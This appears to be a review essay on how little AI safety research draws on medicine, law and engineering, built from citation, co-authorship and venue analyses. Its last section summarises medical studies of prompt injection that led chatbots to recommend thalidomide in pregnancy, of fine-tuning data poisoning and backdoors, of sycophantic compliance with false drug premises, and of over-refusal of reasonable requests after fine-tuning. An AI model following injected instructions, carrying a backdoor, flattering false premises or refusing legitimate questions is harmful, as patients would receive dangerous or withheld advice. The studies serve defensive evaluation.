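Reviewers who read the papers count far fewer relevant studies than keyword searches return. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, looked for tests of whether medical language models still work when someone changes or tampers with the input. They searched medical and computing databases and preprint servers and found 5,331 records after removing duplicates. They kept 33 studies, none from 2023, 6 from 2024 and 27 from the first three quarters of 2025. Ferreira and Rosa (2026), in *Large language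 models in healthcare*, covered a broader subject and kept 78 of the 5,520 records they screened. Both teams also rejected papers for reasons such as having no results, so the discarded records are not all irrelevant to safety, but a keyword total is still not a reliable count of safety research.

It is also unclear how much of this work really falls outside machine learning. Of the 33 robustness studies, 17 were on arXiv and 3 on other preprint servers when Chang and colleagues searched, and only about 9 were in medical journals. The Association for Computing Machinery published 16 of the 27 papers covered by *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare*. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* covers 20 studies, with 8 from mental-health journals, 9 from computer science venues and 3 from venues in between.

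Counting papers on medical subjects overstates how many appear in medical venues, perhaps by a factor of two or three. This weakens the lost-knowledge view somewhat, because machine-learning researchers have a fair chance of coming across a medical paper on arXiv. They are most likely to miss papers that appear only in medical journals.

### Estimating the papers nobody has found

Every search misses some papers, and capture–recapture can estimate how many. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

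Suppose one search finds 200 relevant papers, another finds 150, and 30 are in both. The second search found 30 of the first search's 200, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all the relevant papers, then its 150 papers are 15% of 1,000:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of papers that the two searches found, and m is the number that both found. Together the searches found 320 different papers (200 + 150 − 30), so an estimated 680 remain unseen.

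Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature*, searches, applied this to reports of randomised trials in the journal *Diabetic Medicine*. They searched Medline for the reports and separately went through the journal by hand. The formula gave a total of 160, of which the two methods had missed only about 2. For small samples they recommend a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which adds one to each number to reduce bias:

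N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In the example, this gives an estimated total of 978 papers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 700 to 1,256. The interval is wide because the overlap is only 30 papers.

The method can handle much larger literatures. In *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web*, Khabsa and Giles (2014) applied it to Google Scholar and Microsoft Academic Search. They chose 150 papers from 15 fields and collected everything that each engine listed as citing them. Microsoft's engine had 41.8% of the citing papers that Google's had. Since Microsoft's engine held about 47.8 million English-language documents, they estimated the English-language total at 114 million (47.8 ÷ 0.418). They estimated about 25 million documents in medicine and about 7 million in computer science, so even a small fraction of medical publishing can be a lot of papers.

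The formula assumes that the searches are independent, so that finding a paper in one doesn't change its chance of being in the other. Khabsa and Giles thought this was false of search engines, which tend to pick up the same easily found documents, so they presented their total as a minimum. The same problem could make an estimate of safety-relevant work far too low. If half of 2,000 relevant papers use the phrase "AI safety" and half never do, two searches for the phrase can find only the first half. If the searches independently find 20% and 15% of that half, they return 200 and 150 papers with about 30 in common. The estimate is again 1,000, because the papers that never use the phrase don't affect it.

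Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If one search covers mainly medical journals and the other mainly law reviews, they will share few papers whatever the size of the literature. With an overlap of 3 instead of 30, the estimate rises to 10,000.

Irrelevant results inflate the estimate. Suppose all 30 shared papers are relevant but half of each search's results are not. The correct estimate is then 100 × 75 / 30, or 250, a quarter of the original. Counting a preprint and its journal article as different papers also inflates the estimate, because it makes the overlap look smaller.

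With three or more searches, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, but the estimate can depend on which model they choose. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two reviews for which different models gave different estimates of the number of missing articles, 82 or 127 for one and 140 or 188 for the other.

For AI safety, combining a keyword search with an issue-by-issue reading of selected journals would be better than combining two keyword searches, because a reader can recognise a safety problem whatever the author calls it. This would still provide little information about journals that weren't selected. The published counts can't serve as the two searches because ETO and Azmi and colleagues looked for different things.

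### What a sound count by discipline would require

A count would need one written definition, the same years and the same rules for every discipline. People from medicine, law and engineering should help label the test articles, because even researchers at a single institution disagreed about a quarter of them. Recording narrow AI safety separately from the wider group of safety-relevant work would let readers who disagree about the definition use the same data.

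A paper's discipline also needs a definition. Venue matters most for judging what machine-learning researchers are likely to miss, but the authors' departments and the subject are worth recording too. Machine-learning researchers are more likely to see a medical study at NeurIPS than one in a surgical journal. Preprints should be matched with their published versions, and both venues recorded.

Much of the data needed to count AI safety work by discipline already exists. OpenAlex, a free index of research, assigns a field to each work, and *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) breaks down papers that use language models by those fields. Computer science accounts for 56% of the papers that use one family of models and 71% of those that use several, followed in both cases by medicine, social sciences, engineering and psychology. ETO's *Documentation* for its OpenAlex overlay describes tags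 that mark works as AI safety, assigned by the same classifier the Almanac uses. Anyone could combine these tags with the fields and get a first count in an afternoon.

The classifier's mistakes would distort that count, so someone would have to measure them separately in each discipline. Suppose, hypothetically, that the classifier flags 2,000 of 200,000 medical AI articles. Readers check a random 200 of the flagged articles and find that 120 are right, which suggests 1,200 genuine ones. They then check a random 1,000 of the other 198,000 and find 10 that the classifier should have flagged. That implies 1,980 missed articles, more than the 1,200 it correctly flagged. Given sampling error alone, the number missed could be anywhere from about 950 to 3,600, so the readers would need to check several thousand unflagged articles to get a usable figure.

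Even this check would cover only articles already counted as AI research. That may exclude human-factors experiments and law review articles, and many records have no abstract for a classifier to use. To cover these, readers would have to randomly sample articles from the journals and read the full text.

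## How often AI researchers cite and work with other fields

Citations and co-authorship give some evidence of whether machine learning researchers use work from other fields, which a count of papers by discipline can't show. No published study seems to have counted either one between AI safety and medicine, law or engineering. The closest studies cover AI as a whole, language technology, and the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Their results don't apply to medicine or law, but they do show how AI researchers tend to treat other fields and how easily such measurements go wrong.

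### AI's references since 1950

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traces AI's references from 1950 onwards in the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers and their citations. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. The project's web page, *evolution of AI*, also mentions that AI research has come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science.

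Other fields, including the social sciences, have also not cited AI research in proportion to the growing number of AI papers. Frank and colleagues point to AI researchers' preference for specialised conferences over journals, and to the growing role of industry. In *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, Frank adds that companies have overtaken universities as the central hubs of AI research, and that social scientists are less likely to cite papers from companies. Part of the lag may simply reflect how fast AI has grown. If the number of AI papers doubles in a few years, sociologists would have to double their citations to AI to keep up.

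Researchers outside computer science who use AI cite computer scientists. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) compared papers that use AI methods with papers in the same fields that don't. The AI-based papers cited computer science more, by over 40 percentage points in most fields. The exchange is probably fairly one-sided, because a cardiologist who trains a model has to cite whoever invented the method, but the inventor doesn't have the same reason to cite a cardiologist.

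### Language technology, the best-measured case

*We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed figures for any part of AI. It covers the 3.1 million citations in about 77,000 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-technology research. A classifier with 86% accuracy sorted the cited papers into 23 fields.

| Field cited | Share of citations |
|---|---|
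| Computer science | 81.8% |
| Linguistics | 7.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.8% |
| Psychology | 2.6% |
| Sociology | 1.0% |
| The other 18 fields | 4.2% |

Medicine, law and engineering are among the other 18 fields, so together they received at most 4.2% of the citations. This is probably the closest there is to a direct figure for how much AI researchers cite them, though it covers only one branch of AI and isn't limited to work on safety.

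The share of citations going to computer science rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Among citations to other fields, linguistics fell the most, from 60.3% in 2000 to 26.9% in 2020, and mathematics gained much of that share.

Language-technology research looks insular even for a field that is largely a branch of computing, because its papers cite computer science much more heavily than computer science papers in general do. Wahle and colleagues compared the share of citations each field gives to computer science with the average across fields. Language technology's share was 73.9 percentage points above the average, while that of computer science as a whole was only 32.6 points above it.

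In 1980, only 5% of citations in language-technology papers went to other papers in the field. The share rose to 40% by 2020, and in 2022 it had only just reached the average for all fields. Some of this rise is to be expected as a field grows, because a young field has little of its own work to cite.

To sum up the spread of citations in one number, Wahle and colleagues used a diversity index:

D = 1 − Σp²

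Here p is the share of citations that goes to a given field, and the sum runs over all the fields. The result is the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields. If 80% of citations go to one field and 10% to each of two others, the index is 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34. If the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%, it is 0.625. The index is 0 when all citations go to one field, and about 0.96 when they are split equally among 23 fields.

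According to the paper's abstract, the index for language technology fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, an all-time low. The average across all 23 fields rose by 0.08 between 1980 and 2020. The index for language technology clearly fell, but the size of the fall is less certain than the abstract suggests. In the body of the paper, 0.31 is the value for the citations that language technology receives, while the index for the citations it gives falls by only 0.18 up to 2020, which would leave it at about 0.40. The formula supports the lower figure, because if 83% of citations go to one field, the index can't be higher than 1 − 0.83², or 0.31.

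A more important limitation here is that the index doesn't account for which fields the citations go to. Shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give 0.34 whether the two smaller fields are linguistics and mathematics or cardiology and contract law. A rise in the index would therefore not show that AI researchers had started to cite medical research.

Psychology's share is only 2.6%, but that amounts to roughly 80,000 citations. In *The Incomplete Bridge*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,006 language-model papers from 2023 to 2025 and the 2,544 psychology publications they cite. Machine-learning researchers are clearly aware of psychology research, though psychologists might reasonably want them to pay it more attention.

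### Measurements that reach 2024 and beyond

Wahle and colleagues' data stop in 2022, before language models took over much of AI research. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) cover 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. They reach the more encouraging conclusion that AI subfields have come to depend less on their own literature and more on outside disciplines.

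The two studies are hard to reconcile completely because they use different conferences, starting dates and measures. A subfield can also cite less of its own work while most of its citations still go to computing. The claim that AI research is closing itself off seems fairly safe for language technology up to 2022 but is doubtful for AI as a whole.

The ACL Anthology is also becoming less representative of language technology research. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) studied newer authors with at least three first-author papers on language technology. The share who published mostly at the ACL's own venues fell from 84% in 2019 to 74% in 2024, while the share who published mostly at general machine-learning conferences rose from 5% to 21%. A repeat of Wahle and colleagues' study today would need to include those conferences.

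*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares the number of citations within and between three neighbouring communities (language technology, machine learning and computer vision) with the number expected if authors picked papers from the whole collection without regard to community. In 2022–2024, each community cited its own papers about twice as often as expected (1.99 to 2.26 times). Language papers cited vision papers at only 0.06 times the expected rate. Vision papers cited machine-learning papers slightly more than expected, at 1.12 times.

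These researchers use much the same methods and often work for the same companies. If even they cite each other this unevenly, one would expect only a weak link between AI safety and cardiology by default, which gives some support to the specialisation view.

Low citation counts may mean less in law than in other fields. Draux, in *Fragmentation of AI research*, mapped citations among 172 fields of research from 2014 to 2023. AI, machine learning and computational mathematics were closely connected, whereas computational chemists sent less than 10% of their citations to either AI or machine learning. Draux left commercial law and private law, which includes liability for injuries, off the map because less than 10% of their citations went to any other field. If legal scholars in these areas rarely cite other fields, a low citation count between them and AI safety would mostly reflect their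 general citation habits. Scholars of technology law may well behave differently.

### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship follows a similar pattern, with similar complications. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) studied 101,919 AI papers posted on arXiv between 2014 and 2024. They inferred each author's discipline from earlier publications, assigning a single discipline if at least 90% of those publications fell into one broad category. They then trained a classifier to identify sentences about ethical values or social concerns, including fairness, safety, healthcare and misinformation.

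Teams with a social scientist or humanities scholar devoted an average of 20.9% of the sentences in their abstracts, introductions and conclusions to such matters, compared with 7.8% for teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers. But the purely technical teams' share of all sentences on these matters rose from 49.0% in 2014 to 71.2% in 2024. The share from teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but nobody from medicine or the natural sciences, fell from 25.7% to 3.8%.

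Technical researchers increasingly take on social questions without co-authors from the fields that have traditionally studied them. On the lost-knowledge view, this should cause trouble, because a team without a sociologist may not know what sociologists have already found. Author lists can't confirm this, since the team could have read and cited the sociology. Social scientists may also have moved their work to other venues. Markus and colleagues chose arXiv because it captures the technical community, and sociologists who study AI can publish in many journals.

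The categories are too broad to support conclusions about engineering or medicine in particular. Engineers count as computer scientists, so a paper by a machine-learning researcher and a specialist in aircraft safety would count as the work of a "purely technical" team. Doctors share a category with physicists and biologists.

### Safety and ethics as a co-authorship network

The divide between AI safety and AI ethics is the one part of this subject that researchers have measured in detail. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine were general conferences on AI, machine learning or language technology, and three specialised in ethics, fairness or security. They sorted the papers in three steps:

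1. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "data privacy".
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the title and abstract of every paper with a match and rejected those that were not mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers.
3. They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. A paper with only safety keywords was pure safety (2,874 papers), one with only ethics keywords was pure ethics (2,959), and the other 609 were mixed.

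They scored authors the same way, by combining the scores of their papers, and linked any two who had written a paper together. To keep the network manageable, they included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

Roytburg and Miller's main result is a homophily of 83.1%, meaning that 83.1% of the links joined members of the same community. With two communities of roughly equal size, about half the links would do so by chance. They tested the result against two null models, artificial networks that show what chance alone can produce. In one, they kept all the links and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but changed whom the links led to. They ran each model 1,000 times, and the real network was clearly more divided than either.

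This test is easier to pass than it looks, because the authors' labels come from the same papers that link them. Two people who have written two papers together and nothing else must have the same score, so their link counts as a link within one community whatever the papers were about. Shuffling the authors' labels removes this automatic agreement, so the real network looks divided by comparison even if nobody cares which community a colleague belongs to. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels from them.

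The description of the 83.1% is also misleading. Roytburg and Miller present it as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. But under their own definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because that paper would have to be both pure safety and pure ethics. If the figure covered only pure authors, it would be 100%. Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each mixed author to the side that author leaned towards. Mixed authors, who had used the vocabulary of both sides, made up 2,328 of the 4,564 people (51%) in this supposedly split network.

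A second network in the same study links papers that share an author and labels each paper from its own words, which avoids the problem of shared labels. Homophily in this network was 71.2%, again compared with about half by chance. Only 46.5% of the links involving a safety paper led to another safety paper. This network probably gives the better estimate, and it suggests a real but moderate divide.

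Roytburg and Miller also asked who holds the two communities together. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers and counted how many ran through the best-connected people. The abstract that Roytburg and Miller published in 2026 says that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the bridging connections. The figures behind that sentence are for authors, not papers:

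| Best-connected authors | Share of chains, real network | Labels shuffled | Links changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The top 5% of authors appear in 88.1% of the co-authorship chains between safety and ethics. The figure is 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random, so the concentration has very little to do with the two fields. In most co-authorship networks, a few prolific people connect nearly everyone else. Losing them would weaken contact within each community as well as between the two.

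The study found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five links, noticeably fewer than the 21.5% when the labels were random. However, only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five links, so on this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. Within seven links, there was no statistically significant difference between pairs from the same community and pairs from different ones.

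The keywords are a weak point. When Roytburg and Miller tested them on 225 hand-labelled papers, they found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. The language model removed many of the irrelevant papers, but the study still relied on the keywords to tell safety from ethics, and the two lists divide some subjects oddly. "Scalable oversight" is a safety keyword, while "meaningful human control", "human-in-the-loop" and "AI in healthcare" are ethics keywords. An experiment on whether doctors catch a program's mistakes would probably count as ethics. Two people who study human oversight could therefore be classified differently because they use different words for it.

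The results also depend on the choice of conferences. Roytburg and Miller left out journals and preprints, which excludes much of the research that companies post online. They also measure links between the communities by co-authorship, so a safety researcher who reads widely on fairness but writes only with colleagues from the same laboratory adds no links.

### What safety and ethics researchers write about each other

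Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 study comes closer to measuring what researchers read, because they looked at what AI ethics and AI safety researchers wrote about each other's field. Their ethics sample is the 1,775 papers in the full proceedings of two conferences, FAccT and AIES, since 2018. No peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety, so they collected 1,780 safety papers, including preprints, from an earlier collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

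A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then acted as judge. It gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The first was for engagement, or how directly the authors discuss the other field's positions. The second was for integration, or how far they bring the two fields' concerns into one framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 3 and 4 as high, which gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
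|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Of the 3,536 papers with a full text available, 95.4% count as disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores don't measure intent. Someone who writes about a better way to detect unusual inputs may have no reason to bring up the politics of AI ethics, and the paper will still count as disengaged.

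The scoring also misses some of the contact that matters most for the lost-knowledge view. A safety paper that borrows a technique from ethics purely as a method gets a 2 for integration, which counts as low. If it doesn't also discuss the ethics field's positions, it is classed as disengaged, even though it uses knowledge from that field. A simpler count in the same study may be more useful here. It found that 75% of ethics papers never refer to AI safety and 60% of safety papers never refer to AI ethics. The other 40% of safety papers usually mention AI ethics only in passing.

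To check the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. They then read the model's reasons for the scores they disagreed with and changed their own scores when convinced. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures partly reflect how persuasive the model's reasons were.

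The main result would hold even if the model had misclassified many papers. The 272 papers included 100 drawn at random from those the model had called disengaged. Even if the model was right about all 100, it could be wrong about as many as 3% of the rest of that group, or around 100 papers. That is a lot compared with the 163 papers in the other three modes, but disengagement would still be over 92%. The result depends much more on what counts as engagement than on the model's accuracy.

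When the two fields engage with each other, they often discuss values. Between a quarter and three eighths of the papers in critical bridging and radical confrontation deal with moral reasoning or with teaching models what people want, compared with about a tenth of disengaged papers. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness and resistance to attacks, while a fifth of the disengaged papers do. Since two fields this close give model security so little joint attention, more distant fields may give it even less, though nobody has checked.

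Open hostility is rare. Only 32 papers fall under radical confrontation, and ethics researchers wrote most of them. This is weak evidence against the acceptance view, which holds that researchers reject work from other fields because they don't respect its evidence or priorities. But researchers who don't respect a field can also ignore it, and in these data that would look the same as never having heard of it.

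Neither study includes medical journals, law reviews or engineering journals, though some lawyers and a few doctors publish at FAccT and AIES. The 83.1% and 95.4% figures therefore don't measure the distance between AI safety and medicine, law or engineering. One could guess that this distance is greater, since safety and ethics researchers at least study the same models and attend some of the same conferences.

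### A sample of references from the International AI Safety Report

The influential 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, sets out to summarise the science for governments, so its reference list can at least illustrate how often AI researchers cite other fields. The table below sorts 87 consecutive entries from that list, numbers 140 to 226, by type of venue. An entry that names a conference or journal counts under that venue even if it links to arXiv, and one that names a company as its publisher counts as a company document.

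| Type of venue | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv preprints | 35 | 40% |
| AI, machine-learning and language-technology conferences and journals | 22 | 25% |
| Research institutes and non-profit organisations | 16 | 18% |
| Companies | 9 | 10% |
| Conferences on fairness or on how people use computers | 4 | 5% |
| News | 1 | 1% |
| Medical journals | 0 | 0% |
| Law reviews | 0 | 0% |

The only entry from an engineering society's journal is an article in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*, which the table counts among the AI venues. More than half of the entries are preprints or company documents, so Bengio and colleagues clearly did not require peer review. A general reluctance to look beyond the usual conferences therefore doesn't explain why this part of the list has no medical or legal journals.

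The sample is not random, so it is not a fair basis for judging the whole document. Its entries mostly concern what AI models can do, how to test them and how much computing power they need, and there is little reason to cite medical or legal work on those topics. The chapters on biological weapons, human autonomy and risk management could well cite other fields more often.

A paper's venue is also a poor guide to where its ideas came from. Two of the 87 entries are about people relying too much on language models, which is close to what doctors call automation bias. One appeared at CHI, a conference on how people use computers, and the other is a preprint, so the subject reached Bengio and colleagues through computer science. Another preprint, on an index of how well AI does professional work, has the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the cardiologist Eric Topol among its authors, but it appears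 in the table only as one of the 35 entries from arXiv.

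## Model security and clinician oversight in medical journals

Two fields lose nothing by rarely citing each other if neither has results the other could use. In medicine, papers on model security mostly reuse attacks that computer scientists discovered, and doctors contribute by judging which wrong answers could injure a patient. The papers on oversight are more original because they include experiments on how clinicians respond to misleading output from a machine.

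### Prompt injection in medical advice

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could make a chatbot recommend unsuitable treatments. The study appeared in *JAMA Network Open*, a general medical journal. Five doctors on the team graded 12 scenarios by how much harm the attacker's preferred advice could do. They rated red ginseng for diabetes as moderate, since it might delay proper care, and thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy as extremely high, since the drug causes severe birth defects.

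The main experiment used three small, fairly old models. Each went through every scenario three times with an injected instruction and three times without, for a total of 216 simulated conversations. Each conversation had six turns. Any injected instruction came in the third turn, when the patient asked for a treatment. The team checked the model's recommendation at the fourth turn and its follow-up advice at the sixth.

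| Model | Attacks that worked at the fourth turn | Still working at the sixth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Without an injection, the models made the unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn in only 4 of 108 conversations, so the attack clearly caused most of the bad advice at that turn. The follow-up figures need more careful interpretation because, in the opioid scenarios, bad advice still appeared at the sixth turn in 18 of the 36 attacked conversations, but also in 10 of the 36 without an attack.

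The abstract gives a success rate of 91.7% (33 of 36) for the scenarios with extremely high harm, but there were five such scenarios, which makes 45 attacked conversations. Lee and colleagues seem to have swapped this rate with the one for high harm. The correct rate would be 93.3% (42 of 45), so the mistake doesn't affect their argument.

In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried a refined attack on three flagship models, using only the thalidomide scenario and five runs per model. It worked in all five runs on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the models recommended thalidomide without the attack. This shows that an attacker could fool the best models of the time on a question where a mistake could do severe harm. The results give only a rough idea of how often the attack would work, because five successes in five runs are compatible with a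 true rate as low as 48%. Lee and colleagues conclude that it is too early to let patients use such systems, but 15 runs of one scenario are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

The flagship test also assumes that malicious code is already running in the patient's browser and altering messages on their way to the model. Someone with that much control could perhaps change the answer on the screen instead, without fooling the model. Instructions hidden in documents that a hospital system reads seem a more serious danger. The study mentions but did not test them.

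### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also corrupt a model before anyone uses it, by slipping false or malicious examples into the data it learns from. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, did this to several models at the fine-tuning stage, when developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They then gave the models notes on real patients and counted how often each one made certain recommendations. The results for GPT-4o were typical:

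| Recommendation | Original model | Fine-tuned on clean data | Fine-tuned on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vaccine | 88.1% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| A dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| A CT scan | 64.2% | 75.0% | 92.0% |

The poisoned models still did well on standard tests of medical knowledge. Yang and colleagues compared clean and poisoned versions of GPT-4o nine times. The poisoned version scored about 1.4 percentage points lower on average, but higher in three of the comparisons. One drop, of 6.5 points on questions about research abstracts, was too large to attribute to chance, so the tests did detect some effect of the poisoning. But a hospital would have no clean version of its model for comparison, so it would probably see only a respectable score.

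They also looked for traces of the attack inside the model. Poisoned fine-tuning left larger values among the model's weights. Shrinking these values reduced the success rate of one attack, which pushed unnecessary X-rays, to 72% from 100%, but it helped less against other attacks. Checking for larger weights is therefore a promising way to detect poisoning, though shrinking them is a weak remedy.

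It is less clear how much poisoned data an attacker needs. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the attacks grew stronger as the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data rose, and some kept improving until all of it was poisoned. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, conclude from 41 earlier security studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough, regardless of the dataset's size. The most likely explanation is that the attackers had different goals. Yang and colleagues tried to change the advice for every patient, so each clean example worked against the attack. Clean examples counteract a backdoor much less, because it changes a model's behaviour only when a secret trigger appears.

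Abtahi and colleagues drew on security research, without doing experiments of their own, to ask how the same attacks might happen in a hospital, which requires knowing who handles the data. Radiology technicians, pathology staff and research coordinators all routinely add records, so an attacker among them wouldn't need to break into anything. In one example, 250 altered images in a set of a million cause a program to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. Staff might not suspect an attack, because the errors would look like the unequal care those groups already receive. Privacy law could further delay detection by making it harder to compare records across hospitals.

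All of this is plausible, but the eight scenarios are hypothetical. The paper's own confidence ratings are medium for five of them and low for three. Nobody has tested the proposed defence, which is to run several different models and investigate when their outputs differ.

In October 2026, Goh, Liu and colleagues published a more practical article, *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, on the threats to a hospital's language model before and after it enters use. They cite a *Nature Medicine* study in which a model became more likely to produce harmful advice when false medical statements made up just 0.001% of its training text. They also cite Anthropic research in which backdoors survived the usual safety training, so a hospital can't fix a compromised model simply by training it further.

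The checklist by Goh and colleagues divides the work among staff found in most hospitals. The IT security team checks where a model came from and tests it for backdoors. A clinical committee decides what the model may be used for, developers screen its inputs and filter its outputs, and a clinician approves anything important, such as a change to a patient's medication. Most of the safeguards come from computer security, and the new part is assigning responsibility for each one within a hospital. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme still needs testing in real hospitals.

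### Models that go along with a mistake

Models can also give bad medical advice when nobody is attacking them. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) used drug names to test models for sycophancy. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, but a patient who doesn't know this might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. The team had already shown that the models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain why a model would go along with the question.

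GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 false requests, and the smaller of two Llama 3 models complied with 47. The larger Llama 3 refused most often, but still fewer than half the time. With a prompt that permitted refusal and reminded the models to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each rejected 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason.

Fine-tuning on 300 examples of good refusals also worked. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 100 false requests about cancer drugs that were not in its training examples, up from 12. However, it answered only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and the smaller Llama model answered only 12. Chen and colleagues describe this as a balance between safety and usefulness. Twenty requests are too few to give a reliable rate, but users would soon abandon a tool that refused a quarter of reasonable questions.

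These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates are mainly of historical interest. The test should stay useful longer, because medicine has hundreds of drugs with two names and anyone can repeat it on a new model.

Clinical knowledge can also reveal harm in an answer that contains no error. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (2026) discusses a patient who is afraid of having caught HIV from a door handle. A sycophantic model may take the fear seriously, list some remote possibilities and reassure the patient. A therapist would try to help the patient discover that the feared thing doesn't happen, and the model's reassurance works against that. A test that scored only accuracy and tone might give the answer full marks. The argument is based on clinical experience, and the article reports no experiment on patients to support it.

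### Tests that a clinician would recognise

Doctors have also examined the tests themselves. For the scoping review by Chang and colleagues, two physicians judged whether each of the 33 robustness studies resembled anything that happens in practice. They found that only 11 used scenarios a clinician could plausibly meet. Another three mixed plausible and implausible tests, and 19 were implausible for one of three reasons:

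| Reason | Studies | Implausible test | Plausible counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misrepresentation | 15 | Asking the model to explain why a wrong answer is right | A patient misremembers something, or a colleague makes a mistake at handover |
| Workflow violation | 3 | Replacing key medical words with an artificial blank | A record lists a result as "not documented" |
| Attribute mutation | 1 | Telling the model to swap the patient's sex | Someone corrects an error in the patient's record |

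It takes some clinical experience to distinguish artificial blanks in a patient's record from real gaps, such as a missing blood test. Doctors know that real records are full of gaps, but that these gaps don't look like the artificial ones, so a model's performance on artificial blanks may not carry over to the ward. A programmer may see the two as the same problem, since the model lacks the same information in both cases.

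The label "implausible" needs careful handling, though. Chang and colleagues applied it to an early version of the prompt-injection study by Lee and colleagues because no clinician talks to a model that way. But a security test has to include an attacker. The reviewers accept that such tests answer a different question from clinically realistic ones and that both are necessary. A busy doctor who saw only the label might still dismiss a good security study, much as the acceptance view predicts.

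They also gave the label to the sycophancy study by Chen and colleagues, which is harder to defend. Under the review's rules, a false belief is plausible when it comes from an honest mistake, and the reviewers accepted a study in which cancer patients' questions rested on false assumptions. A patient who doesn't know that acetaminophen is Tylenol seems to be in the same position. Another pair of physicians might well have reached a number other than 11.

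The review's list of studies gives no sign that tests published in medical journals are more realistic than those in arXiv preprints. The review coded 7 of the 17 arXiv preprints as clinically plausible, compared with 3 of about 9 papers in medical journals. Having an expert from the right specialty on the team may matter more. Of the 19 studies with such an expert, 8 were plausible, compared with 3 of the 14 without one. The numbers are small, so either difference could be chance. Still, they give no reason to think that a search limited to medical journals would find the best clinical tests.

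### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Goh and colleagues call a clinician's approval the "final and most critical layer" of their defence, but none of the 28 works they cite is an experiment on whether clinicians notice when a machine is wrong. Lee and colleagues don't cite one either, and they suggest that patients are more likely than health professionals to accept bad advice. Both groups may know the research without citing it. The lost-knowledge view is usually about distant fields, but here the relevant experiments are in other medical journals.

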